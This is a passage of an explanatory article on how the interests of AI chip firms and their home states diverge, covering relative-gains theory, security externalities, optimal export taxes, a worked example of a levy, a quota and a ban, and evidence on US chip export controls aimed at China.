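# Divergent objectives of AI firms and their home states in rivalry models

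## What AI firms and their home states each want

Companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) chips or build AI models earn more when they sell in more countries. Their governments generally welcome this, because foreign sales bring in taxes, pay wages and fund further research. But governments also care who the buyers are, since a chip or model that helps a foreign business may also help a foreign army. The main case today is the United States and China. American firms design most of the leading AI chips and train many of the leading models, and Chinese firms want access to them. Officials in Washington treat Chinese progress in AI as a danger to American security.

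A firm's *home state* is the state where it is based and whose laws can most directly restrict it. A *rival state* is one whose gains in capability the home state counts as its own losses. The United States is the home state of Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. China is a rival state to the United States and the home state of Huawei, which competes with Nvidia.

### The firms and what they sell

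No country makes advanced AI chips alone. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, by Bradford, Li and Waxman, describes the supply chain. American companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use lasers and mirrors to etch circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced of these machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, which assembles them from subsystems built in California and Connecticut. The paper cites an estimate that TSMC makes 92% of the most advanced chips that American companies design and 70% of the chips that China uses.

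Cloud companies buy finished chips in bulk and rent out computing time over the internet, so a customer can use a chip in another country without importing it. Model developers train AI models on chips they own or rent, and most sell access to those models. Others release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run because the trained parameters are published.

| Player | Examples | What it sells |
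|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Nvidia, AMD (US); Huawei, Cambricon (China) | Chips, which another company usually manufactures |
| Chip manufacturers | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | Production of chips to a customer's design |
| Equipment makers | ASML (Netherlands); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Machines for chip factories, and their repair and servicing |
| Cloud companies | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US); Alibaba (China) | Computing time over the internet |
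| Model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (US); DeepSeek (China) | Use of AI models, by subscription or by volume |

Governments subsidise factories, buy AI for their own armies and agencies, and decide which sales may go ahead, but they don't sell the products themselves. Because the supply chain crosses many borders, more than one government may have a say over a single chip.

### Profit and relative gains

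In the simplest economic model, a firm maximises its worldwide profit:

Π = Σⱼ (pⱼ − c) qⱼ − F

Here qⱼ is the quantity the firm sells in country j, pⱼ is the price there, c is the cost of making one more unit, and F is the fixed cost of research and design. Every country has the same weight in the sum because a dollar of profit from Shanghai is worth as much to shareholders as a dollar from Chicago.

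The fixed cost F also explains why firms care so much about market share. Designing a chip or training a model costs about the same whether the firm serves one country or fifty, so each new market helps pay for work it has to do anyway. Customers who have written software for one company's chips tend to stay with that company, so a sale today makes later sales more likely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the potential Chinese market at $50 billion a year, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026).

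A government that cared only about national income would mostly want the same sales as the firm. Political scientists of the realist school argue that governments care about something else too. With no world authority to protect them, states have to worry that a partner will turn today's gains into tomorrow's military advantage. Realists therefore expect states to judge an exchange by *relative gains*, meaning gains measured against what a rival gains from the same exchange, and not just by what they gain themselves. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in 1988, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines critically. In simplified notation:

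U = V − k(W − V)

V is what the home state gains, including the firm's profit, and W is what the rival state gains. The coefficient k measures how much the home state cares about the gap between V and W. If k is zero, the home state cares only about its own gain. Grieco argued that k is always above zero, even between allies.

Lieshout tests the formula on a deal that brings one state 25 units and its partner 60. Suppose the deal is a sale of chips. Both countries gain, and the firm makes a profit. With k at 0.7, the home state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the government narrowly approves. With k at 0.8, it is 25 − 0.8 × 35 = −3, so the government objects even though its own country would gain 25. The firm wants the sale in both cases because its profits do not depend on k. Rearranging the formula shows that the government approves only if V/W is greater than k/(1 + k).

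This assumes that a refusal leaves both countries with nothing. Lieshout mainly criticizes Grieco for ignoring what happens without a deal, and that omission matters a great deal for chips. Suppose another supplier would fill part of a refused order, so the rival still gains 40 and the home state gains nothing. With k at 0.8, refusing now gives the home state 0 − 0.8 × 40 = −32, far worse than the −3 from selling. Two officials who fear the rival equally can therefore disagree about a sale because they have different views of what the rival could get elsewhere.

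Another question is where k comes from, since the formula will fit any decision a government makes if analysts can choose any value. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, proposed deriving the concern for relative gains from the constraints that states face, instead of assuming it as a preference. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post that draws on Powell's work, compares states with firms. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit however many competitors it has, and they explain differences in its behaviour by differences in its market. By the same reasoning, how much a state minds a rival's gains depends on its security environment, such as whether attack is easier than defence. One would then expect k to be high for goods that a rival could quickly turn into military strength and low for goods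 such as soybeans.

The number of states may matter too. In a model by the political scientist Duncan Snidal, relative gains count for less as the number of states grows. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. Snidal replied with a further proof, meant to show that his result does not depend on the disputed assumptions. Even if Snidal is right, his result gives little reason to discount relative gains in AI, because that rivalry is mostly between two states.

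### Civilian and military uses

The size of W depends on what the buyer can do with the product. Officials call an item *dual-use* if it has both civilian and military applications. *Export Controls* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives advanced semiconductors and radars as examples. AI chips perform very large numbers of calculations at once, whatever their purpose, so a data centre that trains a translation system one month can train software for drones the next. Similarly, a model that finds security flaws so that a company can repair them can also find flaws for an attacker. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the US military is a customer too, with recent awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that have a ceiling of $200 million.

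The argument for restricting AI chips rests mainly on what large clusters of them can compute, rather than on their use inside weapons. Bradford and colleagues note that the latest iPhone might use three-nanometre chips, while the latest American stealth fighter still relies on ninety-nanometre chips from twenty years ago (a smaller number means a more advanced chip). Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, warned Congress that sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China would help with nuclear weapons design, cyber warfare and autonomous drones. Nobody outside the Chinese military can easily check that forecast. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer writing in *Export Controls*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Chinese government sees no security advantage in acquiring the H200 and prefers domestic chips. Governments have to set policy using these widely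 differing estimates of W.

### Export controls and who decides them

An *export control* is a rule that forbids selling or transferring an item abroad, or to foreign persons, without a government licence. A *licence* permits a particular transaction, often with conditions on who may use the item and for what purpose.

American law contains both sides of the state's objective. In the US Code's *Statement of policy* (2019), which dates from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress directed officials to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential and harm US national security. It also directed them to use controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy", and to keep evaluating the effect on American technological leadership, which Congress said requires firms that can compete in world markets. It added that controls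 by the United States alone are generally less effective when buyers can easily find the item elsewhere. Congress did not specify how to trade these aims off against each other. In terms of the formula, it listed V and W and left k to whoever applies the law. The Congressional Research Service noted in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) that Congress and the executive have struggled with this balance for decades.

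The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, runs the export licensing system for dual-use goods. In GAO's account, BIS checks each application against its watch lists. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review it, and each recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the application goes up through a dispute process, and BIS then records the final decision. BIS may check a foreign customer before it issues a licence and again after the goods ship.

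BIS is small for this job. GAO counted 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, but most of the growth went to a new office with a different mission. The part of BIS that reviews licences grew from 217 to 218. Officials from the other departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

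The White House sets the general direction and can change it without a new law. Esposito and Sergi describe one such change, in which the administration ended the presumption that BIS would deny licences for H200 sales to China and had BIS review applications case by case. Congress writes the statutes and can take back some of the discretion it has given the executive branch. The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee advanced in January 2026, would give both chambers 30 days to review and potentially block a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a foreign adversary.

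### Treating a state as one player

Many models of international rivalry make the *unitary-state assumption* that a state and its firms act as one player with one objective. In the notation above, the state itself chooses the quantities qⱼ to maximise U, and Π drops out of the model.

There are reasons to treat AI firms and their home state as a single actor. Patell and Guest, who study how the United States could reassure adversaries that fear its AI, focus on the US government even though companies are building the technology. They argue that the government can buy what the companies make, that the two may grow closer, and that foreign governments may see them as one anyway. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's work as part of American state power. These are good reasons when explaining what a rival fears, but they help much less in predicting whether a chip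 sale will go ahead, because the seller and its government may disagree about the sale.

Bradford and colleagues also reach a mixed verdict. They find accounts based on threats and power "generally correct" about why the United States and China have escalated their contest over technology, but these accounts do not explain well which tools each government picks or why it sometimes holds back. Explaining those choices requires looking inside the state, including at business lobbying in the American case.

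The classic alternative is the two-level game. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes leaders as playing at two tables. At home, interest groups press the government for policies they like, and politicians build coalitions among them. Abroad, the government bargains with other governments while trying to satisfy the groups at home. Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to free its oil prices. He argues that probably neither would have done so without foreign pressure, and that the pressure worked only because a faction inside each government already wanted the change.

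Economists often build a *two-level model* somewhat differently. Governments first choose rules, such as a ban or a tax on exports, anticipating how firms will respond. Firms then choose the sales that earn them the most under those rules. The government no longer controls qⱼ directly, a situation that principal-agent theory studies. AI firms also do more than Putnam's interest groups, because besides lobbying at home they sell, invest and negotiate abroad on their own account.

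Race models also differ on whether the players are states or firms. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and lists the "countless nested games" inside each nation among its omissions. For instance, a ruling party that wants to stay in power may prefer policies that harm the country in the long run. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms instead.

"The firm" is also a simplification, because firms have different interests. ASML earns money when Chinese factories buy its machines, and those factories may then make chips that compete with Nvidia's. American cloud companies and model developers may prefer that Nvidia serve them before it serves China. A firm may also want more than profit. Patell and Guest note that several American developers explicitly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, and a company with that goal might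 turn down profitable business that interferes with it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, research also creates a shared risk of disaster, so firms can lose more than sales.

Governments are at least as divided. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, publicly opposed the AI Overwatch Act when it moved forward, although its sponsor, Brian Mast, belongs to the president's party. Both men speak for "the state", but they would put very different values on k.

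## When a profitable sale harms the seller's own state

When a company decides whether to sell a chip abroad, it compares the price with the cost of making the chip. Neither figure includes the harm to the company's home state if the chip strengthens a rival state. Economists call this an *externality*, an effect of a transaction on outsiders that neither buyer nor seller pays for. Smoke from a factory is the usual example. A *security externality* is an externality of a private sale that affects the home state's security.

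A firm that sells q chips to a rival state earns profit π(q), and the chips do harm D(q) to the firm's home state. The firm chooses q to maximise π(q), because it does not bear the harm. The home state would choose q to maximise π(q) − D(q), since the firm's profit is part of national income. A profitable sale leaves the home state worse off whenever D(q) exceeds π(q), even if the firm breaks no law and deceives no one.

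D combines the rival's gain W and the home state's sensitivity k, which are separate variables in Grieco's formula. D can be large because the chips help the rival a great deal or because the home state strongly fears the rival.

### Trade with allies and adversaries

Political scientists used this idea to explain why countries open their markets to some partners and not to others. Gowa and Mansfield's *Alliances, Imperfect Markets, and Major-Power Trade* (2004) extended an argument they first made about a decade earlier, when many scholars blamed trade barriers on a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by protecting its own market whatever the others do. Gowa and Mansfield thought this explanation left out the main obstacle to open markets. Trade lets a country produce more with the same workers and machines, and its government can put the savings into its army. The stronger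 army makes the country's trading partner safer if the two are allies and less safe if they are adversaries, so the same trade deal can have a positive or a negative security externality.

They predicted that countries would trade more freely within alliances than across them, and that this effect would be stronger with two great powers than with several. Data covering eighty years from 1905 supported both predictions. The 2004 article extended the argument to imperfect markets, where a few producers have unit costs that fall as they sell more. Chip design is such a market.

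Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, noted that later tests of whether alliances raise trade had produced inconsistent findings, and argued that researchers needed to look at defence pacts in particular. The theory also gives officials little help in choosing what to restrict, because if the harm comes from making an adversary richer, selling soybeans causes it just as selling chips does.

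Soybeans and chips differ in how quickly a buyer can turn them into military strength. The MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* gives the example of Britain in 1914. Britain at first let its firms keep selling cotton, jute and steel to Germany because it expected a short war, and Germany would need a long time to make military use of them. Sales of AI chips would be harder to justify on these grounds because the chips switch so easily between civilian and military work, although building and fielding a weapon with the results takes longer.

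### Why the buyer's identity matters

Alfaro, Chen and Javorcik (2026), in *The Battle over Knowledge*, place the source of the harm inside the multinational firm. They define a *geopolitical externality* as a cross-border spillover of knowledge that strengthens a rival state, an effect that the firm does not consider and the market does not price. The rival may learn to make a technology that it used to import, gain influence over technical standards, or become harder to coerce. A state that supplies something its rival cannot get elsewhere can threaten to stop supplying it, but loses that leverage once the rival can make its own.

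Economists had already identified several ways a firm's foreign business can hurt other people at home. It can shift profits from domestic companies to foreign competitors. Extra exports can push down the price the whole country gets for its goods. When a factory moves abroad, nearby businesses lose the benefits it brought them. These losses can arise whether the foreign country is a friend or an enemy, and governments can deal with them through tariffs, subsidies and competition policy. A geopolitical externality exists only if the recipient is a rival, and the damage comes through the rival's power as a state.

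The United States responded more harshly to a sale that helped the Soviet navy than to commercial competition from Japan. After the Second World War the Japanese government directed companies to acquire foreign technology through licences, joint ventures and acquisitions, and by the 1980s some of them had reached the technological frontier. The US government was worried about lost profits and responded mainly with trade negotiations and voluntary limits on Japanese exports. But Congress imposed sanctions over the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair of 1987, in which companies had sold the Soviet Union technology for making submarines quieter.

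A similar pattern appears in reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. Alfaro and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2024, China's share of CFIUS cases was 14 to 60 times its share of investment, while the ratio for allied countries was between 1.1 and 1.9.

Officials and companies often blur commercial harm and security harm. The United States adopted fewer than 40 measures aimed at China in each two-year period up to 2016, mostly for commercial reasons. In 2023 and 2024 it adopted 526, and gave national security or geopolitics as the motive for about 30% of them. Alfaro and colleagues point out that domestic firms facing Chinese competition have a reason to describe a commercial problem as a security problem, because controls can protect their profits. Multinationals with large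 sales in China have the opposite incentive. An official who asks industry how large D is will hear from both groups.

### Knowledge that leaves with a sale

Alfaro and colleagues divide what a firm can pass on into three types, which differ in how easily a government can control them.

| Type of knowledge | Where it sits | How it reaches a rival | Main American controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codified | Equipment, chips, designs, datasets, publications | Exports, licensing, copying | Export controls on products |
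| Tacit | The experience of engineers, researchers and managers | Hiring, training, joint research | Licences for individuals |
| Organisational | A firm's routines, management and supplier relationships | Acquisitions, partnerships, joint ventures | Investment screening, conditions on subsidies |

Codified knowledge is the easiest to monitor because much of it crosses borders inside goods. It is also the easiest to replace, since another company may be able to reproduce anything one company can write down. Open-weight AI models, training algorithms and published research are also codified, but they are harder to monitor because they never pass through customs. Alfaro and colleagues observe that governments did not design existing controls for knowledge in these forms.

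People carry tacit knowledge with them. In October 2022 the United States began requiring its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production at Chinese facilities. Such rules can hurt the country that makes them, since the same people also produce knowledge at home. Alfaro and colleagues cite research on the effects of US-China tension, which found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and that the productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States fell by 8% to 11%. Those figures reflect a general climate of hostility, and nobody has isolated the licensing rule's effect.

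Organisational knowledge is hard to obtain without buying a firm or becoming its partner. China long required foreign companies in key sectors to form joint ventures with Chinese ones. The size of the Chinese market gave each foreign company good reason to accept. According to one estimate that Alfaro and colleagues cite, technology transfer on these terms raised Chinese consumption by nearly 5% and lowered consumption in advanced economies by 0.3% to 0.5%. That loss is an ordinary economic externality, and any gain in Chinese military capability would be an additional harm.

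A chip sale fits this scheme only in part, because the buyer can use the chip but doesn't learn how to make one. The main worry is what the buyer will compute, so a security externality has to cover the use of a product as well as the spread of knowledge.

### The export tax on a dual-use good

Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, work out what a government should do about dual-use goods. Their basic model has two countries, each with a firm, households, a defence department and a government. Each defence department uses taxes on households to buy goods from both countries and build military strength, so the foreign military buys some of the home firm's exports.

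Each government chooses its trade taxes and defence budget to maximise the sum of household welfare and a *military contest* term. The contest term, which the country weights by a coefficient β, rises with m_H/m_F, the ratio of home to foreign military strength. A sale that helps the foreign military raises m_F and so reduces home welfare, an effect the exporter ignores.

The best export tax, in simplified notation, is

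t = [1 + (M_H/M_F) × S] / ε

Here t is the tax as a share of the price the foreign buyer pays, and S is the share of the exported good's foreign sales that goes to the foreign military. M_H and M_F are the home and foreign defence budgets. The elasticity ε measures how sharply foreign demand falls when the price rises.

The 1/ε in this formula comes from the money the country can earn on exports, not from security. Firms in the model compete with each other and sell at cost, so their government can collect that money by taxing exports up to the price a monopolist would charge. The rest of the formula is a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges the seller for harm it would otherwise ignore. It includes the home defence budget because making everything the rival's military buys 1% more expensive is worth as much to the home state as 1% of its own defence budget.

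Suppose that ε is 4 and the two defence budgets are equal. If the foreign military buys none of the good, the best tax is 25% of the price. If it buys a fifth, the best tax rises to 30%. But if ε is 8 because the foreign country can easily find substitutes, a tax achieves little, and the best rate falls to 15% even though the military still buys a fifth.

Alekseev and Lin then add supply chains, which matter for chips because some exports come back inside other products. In their example, roughly 20 cents of each dollar of American chip exports to China might end up with the Chinese military, and 10 cents might return to American buyers in electronics. A tax raises the price of both, so the government has to weigh the harm to its own consumers against the harm to the rival's army. In this model, an export ban is a second-best policy that makes sense when the government can only allow or forbid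 a sale and the tax it would have preferred is high.

In a larger version of the model, fitted to a possible conflict between the United States and China, American export taxes imposed alone improved the US military position relative to China's by 1.7%. Chinese export taxes improved China's by 2.1%. Smuggling cut these effects by more than half, while joint action with allies made the American policy about three times as powerful as the Chinese one. Redirecting domestic industry towards defence produced a much larger gain of 11%.

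They also inferred from US defence spending that Washington values winning such a conflict at 2.5 times annual American GDP, but this estimate falls to 36% of GDP if they exclude existing stocks of weapons.

A more serious problem in applying the model to AI is that it measures military use by what armies buy, directly or through suppliers. If a civilian laboratory in China trains a model on American chips and the army later adopts it, the measure may barely count the chips. Alekseev and Lin's measure ranks semiconductors below radio electronics among the goods that the European Union lists as critical on the battlefield. They suggest that chips are easy to stockpile and to replace with civilian versions, while Nvidia's AI chips may be a bottleneck for innovation rather than for the physical production of weapons. They leave innovation to future research. S is therefore probably a poor guide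 to the harm from AI chips that worries the US government.

The model also takes the probability of war as given, so trade can change who would win a war but not how likely one is. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds that more trade significantly reduces both the probability and the intensity of conflict between countries. If the same holds for trade in chips, a tax that reduces sales would make conflict more likely and more intense, an effect the formula leaves out.

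The harm can also occur without a war. *Who Can Control Our Firms?* (Adão and Kooi, 2026) models a crisis in which a foreign government makes a demand, and the home government must accept it or face a conflict that cuts off services from foreign headquarters. The foreign government demands the most that the home government will concede, so no conflict breaks out. But a country whose firms depend heavily on foreign headquarters concedes more because it has more to lose. Companies ignore this effect when they choose their owners and partners, because no single company expects to change the country's bargaining position.

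Adão and Kooi also show that a Pigouvian tax stops working when the government can't observe and verify what it would tax. Chips are easier to tax than advice because officials can count them. When a government can't measure how much a factory relies on advice and management from a foreign parent company, it restricts foreign ownership instead. In American data, military demand and reliance on inputs that are hard to write into contracts together explain 53% of the variation in how strictly CFIUS treats different manufacturing industries.

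### A worked example: levy, quota and ban

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. One firm in the home state sells chips to buyers in a rival state. If it sells q chips, it can charge p = 100 − q for each, and each costs 20 to make. Its profit is

π(q) = (100 − q − 20)q = (80 − q)q

The firm's profit is largest at q = 40, where the price is 60 and the firm earns 1,600. Suppose each chip harms the home state by d = 50. Forty chips then do 2,000 in harm, so the home state's net payoff is 1,600 − 2,000 = −400.

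The home state would choose q to maximise (80 − q)q − dq, which gives

q = (80 − d)/2

With d at 50, the state's best quantity is 15 chips, which gives it a net payoff of 225. The state wants some sales because the keenest buyers will pay far more than 70, the sum of a chip's production cost and the harm it causes. Beyond 15 chips, the firm has to cut its price so much that another sale adds less to its profit than the 50 in harm it causes.

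An *export levy* is a payment to the government on each permitted foreign sale. A levy of 50 per chip raises the firm's cost from 20 to 70, and the firm chooses on its own to sell 15. A levy of 25% on revenue is much less effective because the firm keeps three quarters of the price but still pays the whole cost of production, so it sells about 36.7 chips. The government collects about 581, but the home state's payoff is still about −244.

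| Policy | Chips sold | Price | Firm's profit after levy | Levy revenue | Harm | Home state's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 0 | 2,000 | −400 |
| Levy of 25% on revenue | 36.7 | 63.3 | 1,008 | 581 | 1,833 | −244 |
| Levy of 50 per chip | 15 | 85 | 225 | 750 | 750 | 225 |
| Quota of 15 chips | 15 | 85 | 975 | 0 | 750 | 225 |
| Ban | 0 | n/a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

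The revenue levy does little because it is based on price rather than harm. If chips cost nothing to make, it wouldn't reduce sales at all, since a firm that keeps 75% of its revenue would still maximize that revenue. In this example, the rate would have to be about 71% to bring sales down to 15, and a complete ban would be better for the home state than a 25% levy. The levies Washington has attached to Nvidia's sales to China, of 15% and 25%, were also percentages.

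A quota of 15 chips gives the home state the same payoff as the levy of 50, but the firm keeps 975 under the quota. Under the levy it keeps 225 and the government gets the other 750. A firm that expects some restriction will therefore prefer a quota, unless the government auctions the permits.

The two policies also perform differently when officials make mistakes. Suppose demand is stronger than they expected, at p = 120 − q. Under the levy, sales rise to 25, which is the new optimum, and the payoff is 625. The quota holds sales at 15, for a payoff of 525. But if the sixteenth chip would let the rival do something especially dangerous, only the quota prevents its sale.

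The levy depends on competition as well as harm. A single seller already holds back some sales to keep its price up, so the levy need only equal the harm of 50. If many home firms sold the same chip at cost, the government would need a levy of 65 to raise the price from 20 to 85. The extra 15 is the monopoly mark-up that appears as 1/ε in Alekseev and Lin's formula.

A ban becomes the best policy once d reaches 80. No buyer will pay 100 or more, so no sale can cover both a production cost of 20 and harm of 80. When d is between 40 and 80, a ban is better than unrestricted sales, but a suitable levy or quota is better than either. Officials who compare only a ban with unrestricted sales will miss these better options.

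If d is negative, each sale makes the home state more secure. With d at −20, the state wants the firm to sell 50 chips, ten more than the firm would choose, and could get it to do so with a subsidy of 20 per chip. Whether d is positive or negative for AI chips depends largely on whether sales keep the rival dependent on American technology or help it catch up.

The example counts a dollar of the firm's profit as much as a dollar for the Treasury. Officials may give profit less weight, particularly if many of the firm's shareholders are foreign. If they count a dollar of profit as half a dollar and d is 50, no quota is worth having, because even the first chip adds less than 40 in weighted profit and causes 50 in harm. A levy of 60 per chip still gives a payoff of 150 on sales of 10, because the Treasury gets most of the money.

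A single levy per chip would be right only if every chip did the same harm. A few hundred chips may make no difference to a rival, while enough chips for a very large cluster may let it train models it could not train before. Harm per chip would then rise over some range, and might fall again once the rival had all the computing power it could use.

Finally, the example has no other supplier. Suppose that for every ten chips the home state withholds, another country's firms would supply six of the same quality, a response called *backfilling*. Selling one more chip then adds 0.4 × 50 = 20 to the harm, because most of the damage would happen anyway. If demand for the home firm's chips stayed the same, the best quantity for the home state would rise from 15 to 30.

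## The argument that selling to a rival strengthens the home state

Nvidia and several officials in the Trump administration argue that selling chips to China does the United States more good than harm. In the worked example's notation, they think d is negative. Huang told a Senate committee in December that America gains most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

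Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, summed up the economic case as "Winning the AI race = market share." *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (Hiscott, 2025) quotes that line to dispute it. David Sacks has warned that China is exporting Huawei chips together with DeepSeek models, and that the United States will lose large parts of the world unless its own technology is just as easy to buy. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in a July 2025 television interview that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology, while holding back the best chips.

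Their case rests on four premises:

- Revenue from foreign sales pays for research at home.
- Withholding chips speeds up the rival's own chip industry.
- A rival that relies on American technology is easier to put pressure on.
- The computing power that the rival receives matters less than these other effects.

### Splitting up the harm from each chip

The harm per chip can be written as

d = k − r − s

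Here k is the value of the chip's computing power to the rival, which the home state counts as a loss. It is an amount per chip, unrelated to the coefficient k in Grieco's formula. The term r is the value to the home state, on top of the firm's profit, of the research that the sale funds. The last term, s, is the value to the home state of discouraging the rival's own development through the sale, including any leverage the home state keeps because the rival has no substitute.

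The table uses the same invented demand and costs as before, so the firm always wants to sell 40 chips.

| k | r | s | d | Chips the home state wants sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 15 |
| 70 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 70 | 10 | 80 | −20 | 50 |

Two officials who agree about a chip's military value and the research its sale pays for can still disagree about whether to tax or subsidise the sale if one thinks s is 10 and the other thinks it is 80.

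The formula makes two important simplifications. First, it treats s as a fixed amount per chip. A Chinese chipmaker decides whether to cancel a project based on the supply of Nvidia chips it expects over several years, so s depends more on lasting policy than on any single sale. Second, the formula ignores time. The rival can use the computing power at once, while the benefit of a weaker Chinese chip industry might take years to appear. If that benefit is worth 80 in five years and the home state discounts the future at 10% a year, it is worth about 50 today. Then d is about 10 instead of −20, and the state wants about 35 chips sold, fewer than the firm does.

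### Foreign revenue and research at home

Chip companies have to pay for a design before they sell anything. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* cites a McKinsey estimate that designing a five-nanometre chip costs about $540 million, compared with $175 million for a ten-nanometre one. ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants few controls on chips, gives the example of a firm that spends $400,000 before it makes its first unit. Each unit costs $10,000 to make and sells for about $14,500. The firm earns $50,000 if it sells 100 units but loses $62,500 if controls limit it to 75.

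ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates that American chip companies would spend about $14 billion less a year on research and development (R&D), out of $56 billion, if they lost the whole Chinese market. It multiplies the $77 billion of chips they sold to China in 2024 by the 17.7% of revenue that the American industry spends on R&D. This scenario covers every kind of chip, so it is much broader than the controls on AI chips.

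The same percentage gives a rough estimate of r. In the worked example, a chip that sells for 60 would fund about 10.6 of research, which is close to the 10 in the table. The home state would have to value each dollar of research at more than six dollars for research alone to offset a k of 70, so the case for selling depends mostly on s.

Even an r of 10 may be too high, because companies don't spend a fixed share of each sale on research. A very profitable company that loses a customer can pay for the same projects out of its remaining profits. It has reason to cut research if it runs short of cash, or if a project is no longer worth doing for a smaller market.

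There is good evidence that controls hurt the companies that obey them. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers Washington had put on its restricted lists. They examined 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers. In the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% more than general market movements would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost about $130 billion.

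The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to other exporters to China of similar size in the same industries. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps fearing that those customers would pass goods on, and over three years they didn't find replacements in America or in allied countries.

CSIS's *Collateral Damage* attributes the $130 billion loss to the chip controls of October 2022, but the total comes from listings over twelve years in several industries. It also warns of a possible "death spiral" in which lower revenue leads to less research, weaker products and still lower revenue. The New York Fed results give that fear only limited support, because capital spending did not fall significantly and research spending was not among the main outcomes that Crosignani and colleagues measured.

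Controls on exports to Russia had similar side effects. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a Census Bureau working paper (Basker and Kamal 2026), used export records to study the restrictions the United States imposed in 2014. Affected firms became less likely to send the targeted goods to Russia, as Washington intended, but they also exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries and had lower average payrolls. The share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to the paper, so these side effects now concern more of the economy.

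The study that looked directly at research, Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* for CSIS, found no harm. It used earnings calls to sort the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares by whether the controls had affected them, then compared each group's R&D in the two years before and the two years after each set of controls. After the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, both groups raised R&D by about 30%. After the October 2022 controls, the affected companies raised it by 68% and the others by 27%.

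The result shows that companies with strong demand elsewhere can lose part of the Chinese market and go on increasing their research, but it doesn't show that the loss caused the increase. The 2022 rules applied to the chips and tools that AI data centres need, so the companies they hit were also the ones that benefited most from the AI boom. Schumacher offers this as one likely explanation. The sample also includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, so any that had shrunk too much to stay in it would be missing.

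### When every chip already has a buyer

TSMC can make only a limited number of advanced chips each year. If Nvidia could sell all of its chips to other customers, selling to China would divert chips from those customers without increasing total sales. Hiscott notes that American AI companies have faced shortages and compete with foreign buyers for supply. In Senate testimony, Allen (2025) cited a report that demand for Google's own AI chips exceeded supply and that Google was fully using even its eight-year-old chips.

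A chip shortage makes r much smaller. Suppose a Chinese buyer would pay 60 for a chip and the next American customer in the queue would pay 55. Selling to China then raises Nvidia's revenue by 5 instead of 60, and, at the same research share, r falls from about 10 to less than 1. The home state also loses any extra benefit it would have gained from an American developer using that chip.

This limits how far the New York Fed results apply to Nvidia. The suppliers in that study lost revenue because they could not find other customers, whereas a company with a waiting list already has other customers.

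The objection is weaker over longer periods. Chinese orders may persuade manufacturers to build more capacity, and some older chips may use production lines that American customers don't need. Huang told the senators that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. That would protect American buyers of the newest chips, but making older chips for China could still reduce America's supply of newer ones if memory or factory space is scarce.

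### How controls affect the rival's own industry

The most detailed evidence on how a target responds comes from a 2007 US rule restricting exports to China of goods with military uses. The draft list covered 77 product categories. After a review, officials dropped 18 and controlled the other 59. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. They followed both groups until 2013.

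| Outcome | Change compared with firms outside the controls |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
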